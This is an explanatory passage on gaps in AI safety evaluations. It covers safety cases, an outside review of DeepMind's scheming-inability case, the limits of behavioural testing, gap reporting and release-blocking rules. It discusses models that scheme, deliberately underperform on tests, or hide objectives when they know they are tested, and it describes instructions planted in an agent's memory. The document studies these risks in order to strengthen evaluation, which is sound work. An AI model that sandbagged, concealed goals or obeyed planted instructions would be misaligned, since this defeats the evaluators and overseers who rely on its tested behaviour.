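An auditor may examine only the most visible system. For example, a company's public chatbot could be well controlled while a customised version runs with fewer restrictions in a customer's own data centre. If the agent's developer had also built a version for the retailer's staff that could issue refunds of any size, tests of the public version would provide little evidence about the staff version.

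The configuration may change after the test. For example, a developer might send some customers to a different model at busy times. Outsiders may not notice, because a name such as "latest" can refer to one model this week and another the next. *Silent Updates* (2026), which assesses what AI providers disclose about changes to deployed models, therefore gives no credit for such names. It gives credit for traceability only if an outside evaluator can use public information to connect the model on offer to a specific published safety evaluation.

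Parts of a system that are safe separately may be unsafe together. In another of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the made-up citations in memos from an application that finds the texts itself. Neither study tests whether the application finds every important case. If it misses an important case in 20 per cent of requests and the lawyers don't look for missing cases, 20 per cent of the final memos are defective.

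Security may be strong in one place and weak in another. A company can protect its public service with passwords and usage limits but leave its training systems or stored model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related secrets from at least two leading AI companies. On a smaller scale, the retailer might make every customer log in to the agent but keep the agent's memory in a database that contractors open with a shared password.

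### How a missing test appears in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides an overall claim into narrower ones, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Part of a safety case for the agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent is safe enough to release to the retailer's customers | The claims below |
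| It resists written attacks | Text chat test |
| It does not carry private data or planted instructions into other conversations | None |

The missing test leaves the claim about memory unsupported. If the developer cites the text chat results as evidence for that claim, the gap is harder to see. A reviewer should then record a *defeater*, which is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Here, the defeater is that none of the attacks in text chat continued into a second conversation.

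The developer can remove the doubt by testing the memory, or make the claim unnecessary by switching the memory off. If the developer does neither, someone has to assess the risk and decide whether to accept it.

### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

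1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how people are running it).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, because it did badly on tasks designed to measure them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its logic, worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence and built arguments against the conclusion. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

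The reviewers weighed each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

One reason was that the tests overlapped. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. To see how much this could matter, suppose each distinct test makes the odds that the model lacks the ability 1.5 times higher. Eleven independent tests would multiply the odds by 1.5¹¹, or about 86, but three would multiply them by only 1.5³, or about 3.4. (The 1.5 is invented, and the reviewers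 published no such figures because they considered them too subjective.)

The review presents three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion:

- *The tests cannot bear the weight placed on them.* They were narrow, they overlapped, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed.
- *The case relies too heavily on human oversight.* DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight would stop all but the stealthiest model. The reviewers replied that AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can check.
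- *Testing the product is not enough.* Results for one version do not guarantee the safety of the next unless the company also controls changes, protects its test software from tampering and keeps its oversight in place under commercial pressure.

The reviewers' second counter-case was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The outage didn't require stealth, so it is a good counterexample to DeepMind's headline claim, which covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. It is weaker against the narrower claim about scheming in the body of DeepMind's paper, because the outage was an accident and a deliberate saboteur might still need to hide.

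More fundamentally, the reviewers objected to inferring from a model's behaviour that it lacks an ability. The tests recorded whether the model changed a file or repaired a tool. A model might fail because it did not understand its situation, because it understood but chose not to act, or because it was bad at using the tools. In the last two cases, it could still have the ability DeepMind hoped to rule out. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that built up over time in a persistent memory.

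Barrett and colleagues add that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by black-box testing alone. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about three billion trials without a failure.

The reviewers note that DeepMind had already raised ten of their 20 objections ("defeaters"), including deliberate underperformance and the small number of people in its human comparison groups. DeepMind nevertheless thought the case would hold for the near future and limited it to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

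How serious this is depends on the purpose of the case. The reviewers judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. As research, the case did much of what it should, and the reviewers praised its clear argument and DeepMind's decision to release the tests. It left too many doubts unresolved to support a deployment decision, though the reviewers did not claim to have shown that the model would cause severe harm.

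### Can behavioural tests rule out hidden objectives?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a more general argument. They accept that tests of behaviour can show that a model has a skill, or measure its bias. But a model that conceals an objective during testing can leave the same record as a model with no such objective:

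P(clean record | hidden objective) = P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If a safe model and a model that conceals unsafe behavior are equally likely to produce a clean record, the evaluator cannot use that record to determine which one they have. More tests of the same kind do not help. A model can conceal unsafe behavior more easily when it is aware that it is being tested.

Defenders of behavioural tests reply that the tests can still put an upper limit on the probability of a problem, as they do in aviation. This is right if concealment is imperfect. Suppose a model with a hidden objective has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in each test, independently of the others. It would get through 1,000 tests undetected about 37 per cent of the time, but through 5,000 less than 1 per cent of the time. But nobody knows how often, if ever, a model concealing an objective would reveal it. Seth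 and Sankarapu also point out that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and nothing comparable limits how an AI model can fail.

A stronger reply is that the people deploying a model may not need to know its objectives. They can limit what it can do, so that the risk stays acceptable even if it is misaligned. Researchers call this *AI control*. For instance, the retailer could have separate software reject any refund above £50, whatever the agent intends. Seth and Sankarapu consider control a complement to their approach, because some laws concern the model itself and not the restrictions around it. For a deployment decision, though, control may be enough if the restrictions work. Showing that they work also requires evidence, which the evaluator does not have for the agent's monitoring.

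Seth and Sankarapu also propose looking inside the model. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. That is much better than a test that cannot tell deceptive responses from honest ones, but applying the result to another model would again require showing that the two models are similar. They acknowledge that these methods are immature and suggest a voluntary trial combining three kinds of internal evidence. If the trial fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

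### What would fill the gap in the agent's memory

How much a substitute helps depends on how many of the memory's possible flaws it could have revealed. Let *s* be the chance that a flaw in the agent's memory would also be present in whatever the evaluator tested instead, and *d* the chance that the test would catch it. Then:

P(substitute passes | memory flawed) = 1 − *s* × *d*

Suppose, as before, that the memory has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that each test catches 80 per cent of the flaws in whatever it examines. The figures below are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the substitute always passes when the memory is sound.

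| What the evaluator tested | Chance that it shares the flaw (*s*) | Chance of a flaw in memory after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The same memory, in the same version and setting | 100% | 1.0% |
| The memory in last year's version | 70% | 2.3% |
| Text chat | 5% | 4.8% |

A better test of text chat would hardly change the last figure. Even if the test caught every flaw in text chat, the chance of a flaw in memory would be about 4.8 per cent, because the test does not cover memory.

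Substitute evidence *closes* the gap if no remaining difference between it and the missing test could plausibly change the finding. Another evaluator's results would do this if they covered the same version of the memory, with the same settings and tools, under attacks spread over several conversations. Inspecting the design might close part of the gap. If the inspection confirmed that the agent can never read one customer's stored data while serving another, it would rule out leaks between customers, but not attacks in which a hostile document plants an instruction in a customer's memory that takes effect the next time that customer returns.

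The substitute *narrows* the gap if it covers some of the ways the memory could fail and the evaluator can say which. Results for last year's version would narrow it if the developer listed every change since then and the evaluator repeated a few of the hardest attacks on the new version. The gap stays *open* if the substitute covers almost none of the possible failures, as with text chat, or if nobody can tell what it covers, as with a letter that gives no results.

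A direct test would be better than any of these, and only a lack of time prevented it. The evaluator could open two customer accounts, give the agent a secret in one, and ask for it in the other. The evaluator could also plant an instruction and return the next day to see whether the agent follows it. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the upper limit on the success rate of such attacks would be about 1 per cent, and the evaluator would not need to argue about how closely the memory resembles something else.

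## What the published report should say about its gaps

If the evaluator has no time for those 300 attempts, the agent's memory will be untested when the report is due. The evaluator then has to tell the retailer in the report what is missing and how much it matters. Several organisations have proposed standards for evaluation reports, but few of these standards cover evidence that the evaluator asked for and did not get.

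### What existing standards ask for

Researchers and evaluators wrote three of the proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out the contents of an audit report. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), presents a reporting template based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published in December 2025. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard.

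Governments and developers have written guidance too. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers automated tests, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers reporting in general. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a developer's recommendations. Under the European Union's code of practice, the developer itself writes a "model report" for the European Commission's AI Office.

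| Proposal | What it asks for about gaps | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Exclusions and the reason for each, including denied access | How each exclusion affects the conclusion |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Whether access was insufficient, and the likely effect on the risk judgement | Whether the developer refused a request |
| Staufer and colleagues | The access and resources auditors had, and the limits of their findings | Requests that the developer turned down |
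| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Aspects of a skill that the test leaves out | Refused access, and how to interpret results |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Uncertainty, caveats and sources of error | What developers withhold from evaluators |
| OpenAI | Results distorted by refusals, shortcuts or faulty tasks | Refused access |
| EU model report | The access outside evaluators had, and conditions that would undermine the case for release | Requests that the developer turned down |

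Only Brundage and colleagues mention denied access explicitly, but they put exclusions in the report's scope section and the auditor's reservations in its conclusions, without requiring the auditor to connect the two. An auditor could list "monitoring: access denied" under scope and then write a conclusion that ignores it. SecureBio avoids this problem by telling readers how insufficient access probably affected the judgement of risk.

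The EU model report and the *Audit Cards* template share a different weakness. Both call for a description of the access evaluators had, so a developer could describe all of that access accurately and in detail without mentioning that it had withheld access to the monitoring system.

OpenAI's playbook is strongest on results that are hard to interpret. It recommends that evaluators report how many samples were unusable because the model refused the task, and that they call a score a lower bound if performance was still improving when the testing budget ran out. One of its examples is METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts.

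### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues also examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. For each of nine items in their template, they gave a report 0 if it said nothing, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it was comprehensive. The overall average was 0.86. Five of the items show how uneven the reporting was:

| Item | Average score, out of 2 | Reports that mentioned it |
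|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 | 18 of 20 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 | 20 of 20 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 | 12 of 20 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 7 of 20 |
| How auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 | 3 of 20 |

Nearly all the reports discussed limitations, but none described access comprehensively. In 13 of them, developers were reporting on their own models and may have seen no need to explain what access they had. The other seven came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and only three of those mentioned access.

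The scores measure how thoroughly a report describes the work, not how good the work was. A report could score 2 on outside review by stating that there was none and explaining why. An evaluator with poor access could therefore have earned full marks by describing that access.

All 20 reports are older than AEF-1, so reporting may have improved since then. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). But newer evidence about public test scores is discouraging. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues analysed nearly 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7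 per cent of the fields they looked for. Most of these results are ordinary benchmark scores, so they are better evidence of general reporting habits than of how safety evaluations are reported.

### An entry for each gap

The retailer can learn what to do about each gap from a short entry on it, but not from a general section on limitations. The entry below is for the monitoring system in the customer-service agent, with invented details where the example lacks them.

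| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Misuse monitoring, agent version 2.1 |
| Planned test | Hide 200 abusive conversations among ordinary ones, count how many the system flags, and read a sample of past alerts |
| Status | Access refused |
| Cause | The developer cited customers' privacy. It also rejected a supervised session with names removed |
| Who could remove the obstacle | The developer's board, which has not answered the evaluator's request |
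| Substitute evidence | A letter saying that the system works. The developer has test results but would not share them. The gap remains open |
| Claims affected | "The developer will notice abuse of the agent" has no support |
| Possible size of the effect | The share of abuse caught could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Up to 20 successful spoken attacks a month could go unnoticed |
| Date for review | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the developer grants access or changes the monitoring |

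The "cause" field records the rejected compromise as well as the stated reason, because both affect how suspicious the refusal is. The next field names someone the retailer can press. For the voice test, this would be the evaluator.

The size of the effect is the hardest field to fill in when there are no results. It is still possible to show what depends on the missing number:

unnoticed successes = attacks × success rate × (1 − share caught)

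Suppose the retailer expects 2,000 spoken attacks a month and about 1 per cent succeed, as in the finished voice trials, which makes 20 successful attacks. If the monitoring catches 90 per cent of them, two go unnoticed, and if it catches none, all 20 do. The evaluator can't tell which is closer to the truth, but the retailer can now judge whether 20 unnoticed attacks a month would be tolerable. The figure covers only spoken attacks and depends on the retailer's guess of how many there will be.

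"Claims affected" should include claims people are likely to make later. For example, the retailer might announce after six months that it has found no serious abuse, and that claim would rest on the untested monitoring.

The entry needs a review date and an event that would trigger a review sooner. A developer might change the monitoring the day after publication, but an entry with no date could stay open indefinitely if the event never happens. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop holding. Staufer and colleagues ask auditors to list the changes that would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use.

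An evaluator should also open an entry for any component that drops out during contract negotiations, because the final plan will not mention it.

### Three specimen conclusions

The overall conclusion has to make clear whether the gaps leave it standing. In the specimens below, the evaluator and the retailer have agreed written criteria for what counts as safe enough. An unqualified conclusion might read:

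> Version 2.1 of the agent meets the agreed safety criteria for service by text and telephone. We obtained sufficient evidence on all ten components.

To write this, the evaluator would need to have tested the memory and seen the monitoring catch enough planted abuse. They would also need to have run the missing voice attacks, or shown from the logs that the crash was unrelated to those attacks.

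A qualified conclusion might read:

> Version 2.1 of the agent meets the agreed safety criteria, except for the possible effects of its memory, which we did not test. We do not know whether the agent reveals one customer's data to another or follows instructions that an attacker stored earlier.

This would be right if the developer had opened the monitoring to testing and it had passed, the voice result was sound, and memory was the only important gap left. The possible damage would also have to be limited, for instance by separate software that blocked large refunds whatever the memory contained. If a stored instruction could corrupt any later conversation, the exception would be too broad for the rest of the conclusion to hold.

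A disclaimer might read:

> We express no conclusion on whether version 2.1 of the agent meets the agreed safety criteria. The developer refused us access to the monitoring that should check every conversation for abuse, and we found no adequate substitute.

The facts of the example justify only this version, even if the developer's privacy concerns are genuine.

All three are more useful than a sentence like "The agent performed well, subject to the limitations in Appendix C". An evaluator could write that sentence in any of the three situations, so the retailer could not tell which one applied.

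### Why the exception belongs beside the conclusion

People quote a report's conclusions without the rest of the report. The retailer's managers may read only the first paragraph, and the developer may copy it into an advertisement. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. Under that scheme, a reservation that appeared only in a technical appendix might never reach the public. But they also suggest having the auditor attest that a company's published summary is fair, which would give the auditor a chance to object.

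Reports can discourage selective quotation by stating their conclusions and doubts in the same sentence. In its November review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR used a single bold sentence both to agree that the risk was low and to express doubt about the early warning threshold. Anyone quoting only the agreement would have to cut that sentence in half.

The conclusion should list only material gaps, because readers would struggle to find the exceptions that matter among every crash and skipped test. The untested memory is material because the retailer could switch memory off. An interrupted voice test whose cause is clear from the logs is immaterial and can stay in the table of gaps.

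### Redactions and what the evaluator can say about them

A redaction removes evidence that the evaluator has seen from the published report. The developer knows best which details are secret, but it also gains most from hiding embarrassing ones. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum therefore proposes limiting how long the redaction process can take and allowing redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft, but does not let them redact results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. It withholds dangerous biological information on its own initiative, after checking the information against a set list or consulting outside experts.

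Even with a closed list, somebody has to decide whether a given passage is covered by it. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. An arbitrator has no stake in the result, but a dispute could delay a report past the release it was meant to inform. One solution is to publish on time with the disputed passage removed and the removal marked, then restore the passage if the developer loses.

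Readers also need to know whether the withheld material affected the findings. For its two November publications on Anthropic, METR secured the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also described, at least in general terms, every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

Suppose the developer's board relents and the evaluator tests the monitoring. The report might then say:

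> At the developer's request, we removed the rules that trigger an alert from the published report, because attackers could use them to avoid detection. We agree with that reason. The rules made us slightly more confident in the monitoring, but the published results alone would support our conclusion.

The last sentence lets readers see whether the hidden evidence was alarming or reassuring, which they can't tell from "affected our conclusion" alone. It also lets them see whether the public evidence would be enough on its own. If it would not, readers are relying on the evaluator's judgement and honesty, and they should know that.

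Evaluators cannot describe some redactions even in this much detail, as METR found at Anthropic. They can still state that undisclosed evidence influenced a particular finding. The contract has to give them the right to do so, because a developer has little reason to grant it after seeing an unfavourable draft.

### Whether caveats become boilerplate

A caveat is informative only to the extent that evaluators leave it out when it doesn't apply. If every report includes the caveat that "testing cannot cover every situation", readers learn nothing from it about the particular system. For example, suppose 30 per cent of evaluations have an important gap, and evaluators add a caveat to 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. An evaluation with a caveat then has a 79 per cent chance of having an important gap. If evaluators added a caveat to every evaluation, that chance would be only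 30 per cent.

Most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined discussed limitations at a high level, without relating them to particular choices of method. One OpenAI system card described only limits on what the evaluation covered, such as classified information, and left out limits of the procedures. A report on Cohere's Aya model was much more specific, with details about prompting, languages, the toolchain and reproducibility.

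A caveat is probably too general if it would still be true in a report on a different product. "The developer rejected a supervised session with names removed" is specific enough because it would not be true there. Most of the fields in the gap entry require this kind of detail.

Fixed fields can also produce answers that are accurate but unhelpful. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives an example from AEF-1's checklist, which includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. METR's November assessment of Anthropic recorded "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was correct because the question doesn't cover job offers. A form for reporting gaps would also miss some limits that its questions don't cover, so it needs a final open question about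 anything else that limited the work.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hopes of being invited back. An evaluator who wants to return might prefer a vague caveat to a plain statement that the developer refused access. Standard labels help a little, since "access refused" leaves less room for tactful wording, but they don't remove the incentive to be vague.

Longer forms also have drawbacks. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists take a lot of effort and that evaluators have historically not adopted them widely, so they designed their format to be useful even when incomplete. The Canadian AI Safety Institute adds that overly rigid templates can encourage gaming. The gap entry adds little work by comparison because the evaluator fills it in only where something is missing, which in the example means three entries for ten components.

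### Whether naming a gap helps attackers

Reporting that nobody tested the agent's memory helps the retailer more than it helps attackers, because the retailer can switch the memory off or pay for a test. The disclosure carries some risk, since an attacker who reads it might try the memory first. But attackers can discover the memory by talking to the agent, and trying an attack takes little effort. They also learn less from "Access refused" than it might seem, since the monitoring may work well.

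Publishing some technical details could help attackers. If a particular sound crashed the voice software, for example, a recording of it could help someone crash the agent. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions and successful methods of attack from the public, but to describe how they built and checked the tests. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who need to know about vulnerabilities to fix them. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Information about the customer-service agent could be shared as follows, with the retailer added because it has to decide whether to use the product.

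| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Public | The conclusion with its exceptions, and for each gap the component, status, general cause, claims affected and review date |
| Retailer | The complete gap entries, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Regulator and developer's board | The full report, the redacted passages and the correspondence about refused access |
| Developer's security staff | The attacks that succeeded and any input that crashed the software |

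In the public version, the evaluator can leave out how to exploit a weakness but should still state that a gap exists and how it affects the conclusion. Occasionally, even naming the component would be dangerous until the developer has fixed it. The evaluator could then tell the board and the regulator immediately and the public on a set later date. Until then, the evaluator should not publish an unqualified conclusion that the undisclosed gap contradicts.

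Officials benefit from fuller disclosure only if they can obtain it. In November 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment of research speed. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, citing commercial sensitivity. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

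The committee therefore had little more to go on than any member of the public. The EU code avoids this problem for one regulator, the AI Office. Signatories agree to give it their model reports without redactions, except those required by national security law, and to publish a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Where no such commitment exists, the evaluator can negotiate for one before starting work. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators communicate promptly and without filtering with the companies' boards and other oversight bodies. A contract for the customer-service agent could go further and name the people who will receive the full report, so that the developer cannot choose them after reading the findings.

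## When partial coverage should block deployment

The retailer now knows what nobody tested, but still has to decide whether to let the agent talk to customers. The evaluator should not make that decision. An evaluator can say how well the evidence supports a claim, but has no special insight into how much the agent would benefit the retailer or how much harm the retailer is willing to risk. An evaluator who also had to decide on deployment might soften a verdict to avoid holding up a useful product.

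A retailer could reasonably release an agent despite a disclaimer if the agent could do little harm. It could also reasonably hold back an agent whose report had only one exception, if a failure in the unassessed area could ruin the business. The retailer should write down in advance what it will do after each kind of verdict, because it may have announced a launch date by the time the report arrives.

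### Weighing the benefit against the possible loss

Suppose the developer has opened its monitoring to the evaluator and the monitoring has passed, the voice result is sound, and only the agent's memory is untested. Let *B* be the benefit of using the agent for a year, *L* the loss if the memory has a serious flaw, and *p* the probability of such a flaw. The average value of deploying the agent without a test is:

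*B* − *pL*

Not deploying is worth zero, so deploying without testing is better only if the probability of the loss (*p*) is below the benefit divided by the loss (*B*/*L*). If the benefit is £100,000 and the loss is £5 million, the threshold is 2 per cent.

The retailer can also test the memory first and deploy the agent only if the memory is sound. With a perfect test, this is worth (1 − *p*)*B* on average. The retailer should pay no more for the test than the difference between that figure and the value of the better of the other two options.

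| Chance of a flaw | Deploy untested | Do not deploy | Test, then deploy if sound | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 3% | −5 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 5% | −15 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the chance of a flaw is 3 per cent, the retailer should wait. At 1 per cent, deploying without the test is better than not deploying, but the test would still be worth up to £49,000. An imperfect test that catches 80 per cent of flaws and never fails a sound memory is worth less, about £39,000 at 1 per cent and £68,000 at 3 per cent.

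Testing also takes time. If the benefit builds up evenly over the year, each week of delay reduces it by about 0.19. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, waiting for a free and perfect test is better than deploying untested if the wait is shorter than about 25 weeks.

In the invented estimates for substitute evidence, only a direct test of the memory brought the chance of a flaw below this threshold. Good results from last year's version left it at 2.3 per cent, just above the threshold.

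The threshold also depends on whose losses count. If the memory leaks addresses, customers suffer much of the harm. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss has an *L* of 50, so deployment is worthwhile for the developer until the chance of a flaw reaches 20 per cent. It could therefore sincerely recommend a release that is bad for everyone else.

For the most capable models, the possible loss may be so large that the threshold is too small to use. If the loss were ten million times the benefit, the retailer's comparison would justify deployment only if the chance of a flaw were below one in ten million, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The decision then depends more on whether independent safeguards would limit the damage.

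### When the probability is only a range

Evaluators can rarely give a single figure for *p*. If the evidence supports anything from 0.5 to 3 per cent, the value of deploying untested ranges from 7.5 down to −5, and careful people could disagree about what to do.

Someone who compares only the worst cases will wait, because −5 is worse than zero. Someone who considers every value in the range equally likely will use the midpoint, 1.75 per cent, and deploy. A third approach minimises the largest possible regret, which is how much worse a choice could turn out than the alternative. The largest regret is 5 for deploying and 7.5 for waiting, so this approach also favours deployment. With only these two options and a range that includes the threshold, minimising regret always means comparing the midpoint with *B*/*L*.

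If the top of the range were 6 per cent instead of 3, the midpoint would be 3.25 per cent and the retailer would wait under all three approaches. The choice of upper limit can therefore determine whether the retailer deploys, and whoever proposes it should have to defend it. If nobody has a basis for an estimate, the retailer should wait.

People who disagree about all this can still agree to run the test. A perfect test of the memory is worth at least 2.45 anywhere between 0.5 and 3 per cent, so the retailer should pay for one if it costs less than that, including the cost of delay.

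### Releasing without the untested feature

The retailer could also release the agent with its memory switched off. If the memory contributes 2 of the 10 units of benefit, the agent is worth 8 without it. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the untested complete agent is worth only 5, so the retailer should leave the memory out.

This option makes the threshold for including the memory much stricter. Including it would risk a loss of 500 to gain an extra 2, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is below 0.4 per cent. The 2 per cent threshold applies only if the retailer must take the whole product or nothing. Partial release also reduces the loss from each week of waiting from 0.19 to about 0.04, because the retailer is without only the memory.

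Switching off a feature changes the system the evaluator tested. For example, the hand-over to human staff might rely on the memory to summarise earlier complaints, so the evaluator should repeat a few tests with the memory off. The retailer also needs a promise that no later update will turn the memory on before someone has tested it.

Monitoring is different because switching it off would remove a safeguard. The retailer would have to either replace it, perhaps by having its own staff review every conversation that leads to a refund, or reduce the damage from unnoticed abuse. If separate software capped refunds, reducing the possible loss from 500 to 100, the threshold would rise from 2 to 10 per cent.

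A developer can also limit who gets the product. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch.

Making a release smaller does not by itself make it worthwhile, because the benefit can shrink along with the possible loss. If the retailer offered the agent to 5 per cent of its customers, the benefit might fall to 0.5 and the possible loss to 25, which leaves the threshold at 2 per cent. A small release might let the retailer discover a flaw before it affected everyone else, but only if someone notices it, so the retailer may learn very little from a trial with untested monitoring. Limiting the number of users also helps less when a single user could use a dangerous capability to cause a catastrophe.

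### Five rules for blocking a release

The retailer may not want to argue about probabilities every time a product arrives. A fixed rule is easier to agree on in advance and harder to relax under pressure. The next table applies five possible rules to the customer-service agent, first with all three gaps and then assuming the monitoring has passed and the logs show the voice crash was unrelated to the attacks.

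| Block the release if ... | With all three gaps | If only memory is still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| there is any gap | Block | Block |
| fewer than 80 per cent of components have full results | Block, at 70 per cent | Release, at 80 per cent |
| a gap is material or pervasive | Block | Block, or release without memory |
| the developer caused a gap | Block, because of monitoring | Release, unless the developer set the deadline |
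| plausible missing results would cross a safety limit | Block | Block, or release without memory |

All five rules block the agent in its original state, but their results differ in the second case. Each rule can also be manipulated.

A rule that blocks deployment over any gap sets the acceptable probability of a flaw at zero. The 180 unfinished voice trials would block the agent even if a full disk had caused the crash. Developers would respond by removing gaps from the list. They could leave the memory out of the test plan, call it "not applicable", or treat it as part of the language model, which has passed. They could also run a quick, shallow test just to have a result to report. The evaluator can make this harder by basing the list of components on what the retailer wants a verdict on.

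If deployment depends on a coverage percentage, a developer can raise the figure without any new testing. If seven of ten components have passed, including text chat, dividing text chat into six languages and counting each as a component makes that 12 of 15, which raises coverage from 70 to 80 per cent. Fixing the list of components beforehand prevents this, but the rule still treats untested monitoring like any other untested component.

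A rule that blocks deployment when gaps are material or pervasive directs attention to the consequences of a gap, but it relies on judgement, so a developer can look for a lenient evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI sees this danger in a draft law from Anthropic that would let evaluators certify themselves. He expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). A retailer can reduce the problem by choosing and paying the evaluator rather than leaving this to the developer.

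One rule is to block deployment when the developer caused the gap in coverage. Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by hiding a component it knows to be flawed. But it could delay access to its monitoring until the last afternoon, so that the evaluator runs out of time and records "not run" instead of "access refused". A contract should therefore set a date by which access must begin. Evaluators could also abuse the rule by demanding access to everything and treating any refusal as grounds for blocking. The rule also does not cover dangerous gaps that are nobody's fault.

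**Plausible results beyond a safety limit.** The verdict depends on what counts as "plausible". In the voice test, the agent passes if the missing attacks could have succeeded at most three times as often as the finished ones. If they could have succeeded ten times as often, the overall rate could be nearly 2.6 per cent, above the 2 per cent limit, and the agent fails. The evaluator and the retailer should set both the limit and this multiple before the test, and reconsider the multiple only for reasons such as evidence about what caused the crash.

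The last rule is the closest to the simple model because it accounts for both how likely a bad result is and whether it would matter, but it needs some results to work with. A sensible policy would use it for partly finished tests, judge materiality where there are no results, and block deployment when access to a material component is refused. The customer-service agent would stay off the market until the developer opened the monitoring or the retailer replaced it. The agent could then go on sale without its memory.

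### Objections to blocking

Every evaluation leaves something out, so a rule that blocks deployment over any gap could block every product. This is a decisive objection to that rule, but not to the others. The threshold in the simple model is above zero, and a retailer can accept many small gaps without accepting a large one.

Delay can also harm people, because customers wait longer for help and a rival with a less careful evaluator may reach the market first. The retailer can account for these harms by including them in *B*. Raising *B* from 10 to 20, for instance, would double the threshold to 4 per cent. But the harm depends on how long the delay lasts, so a week spent testing the memory is much easier to justify than an indefinite wait for a definition of "safe".

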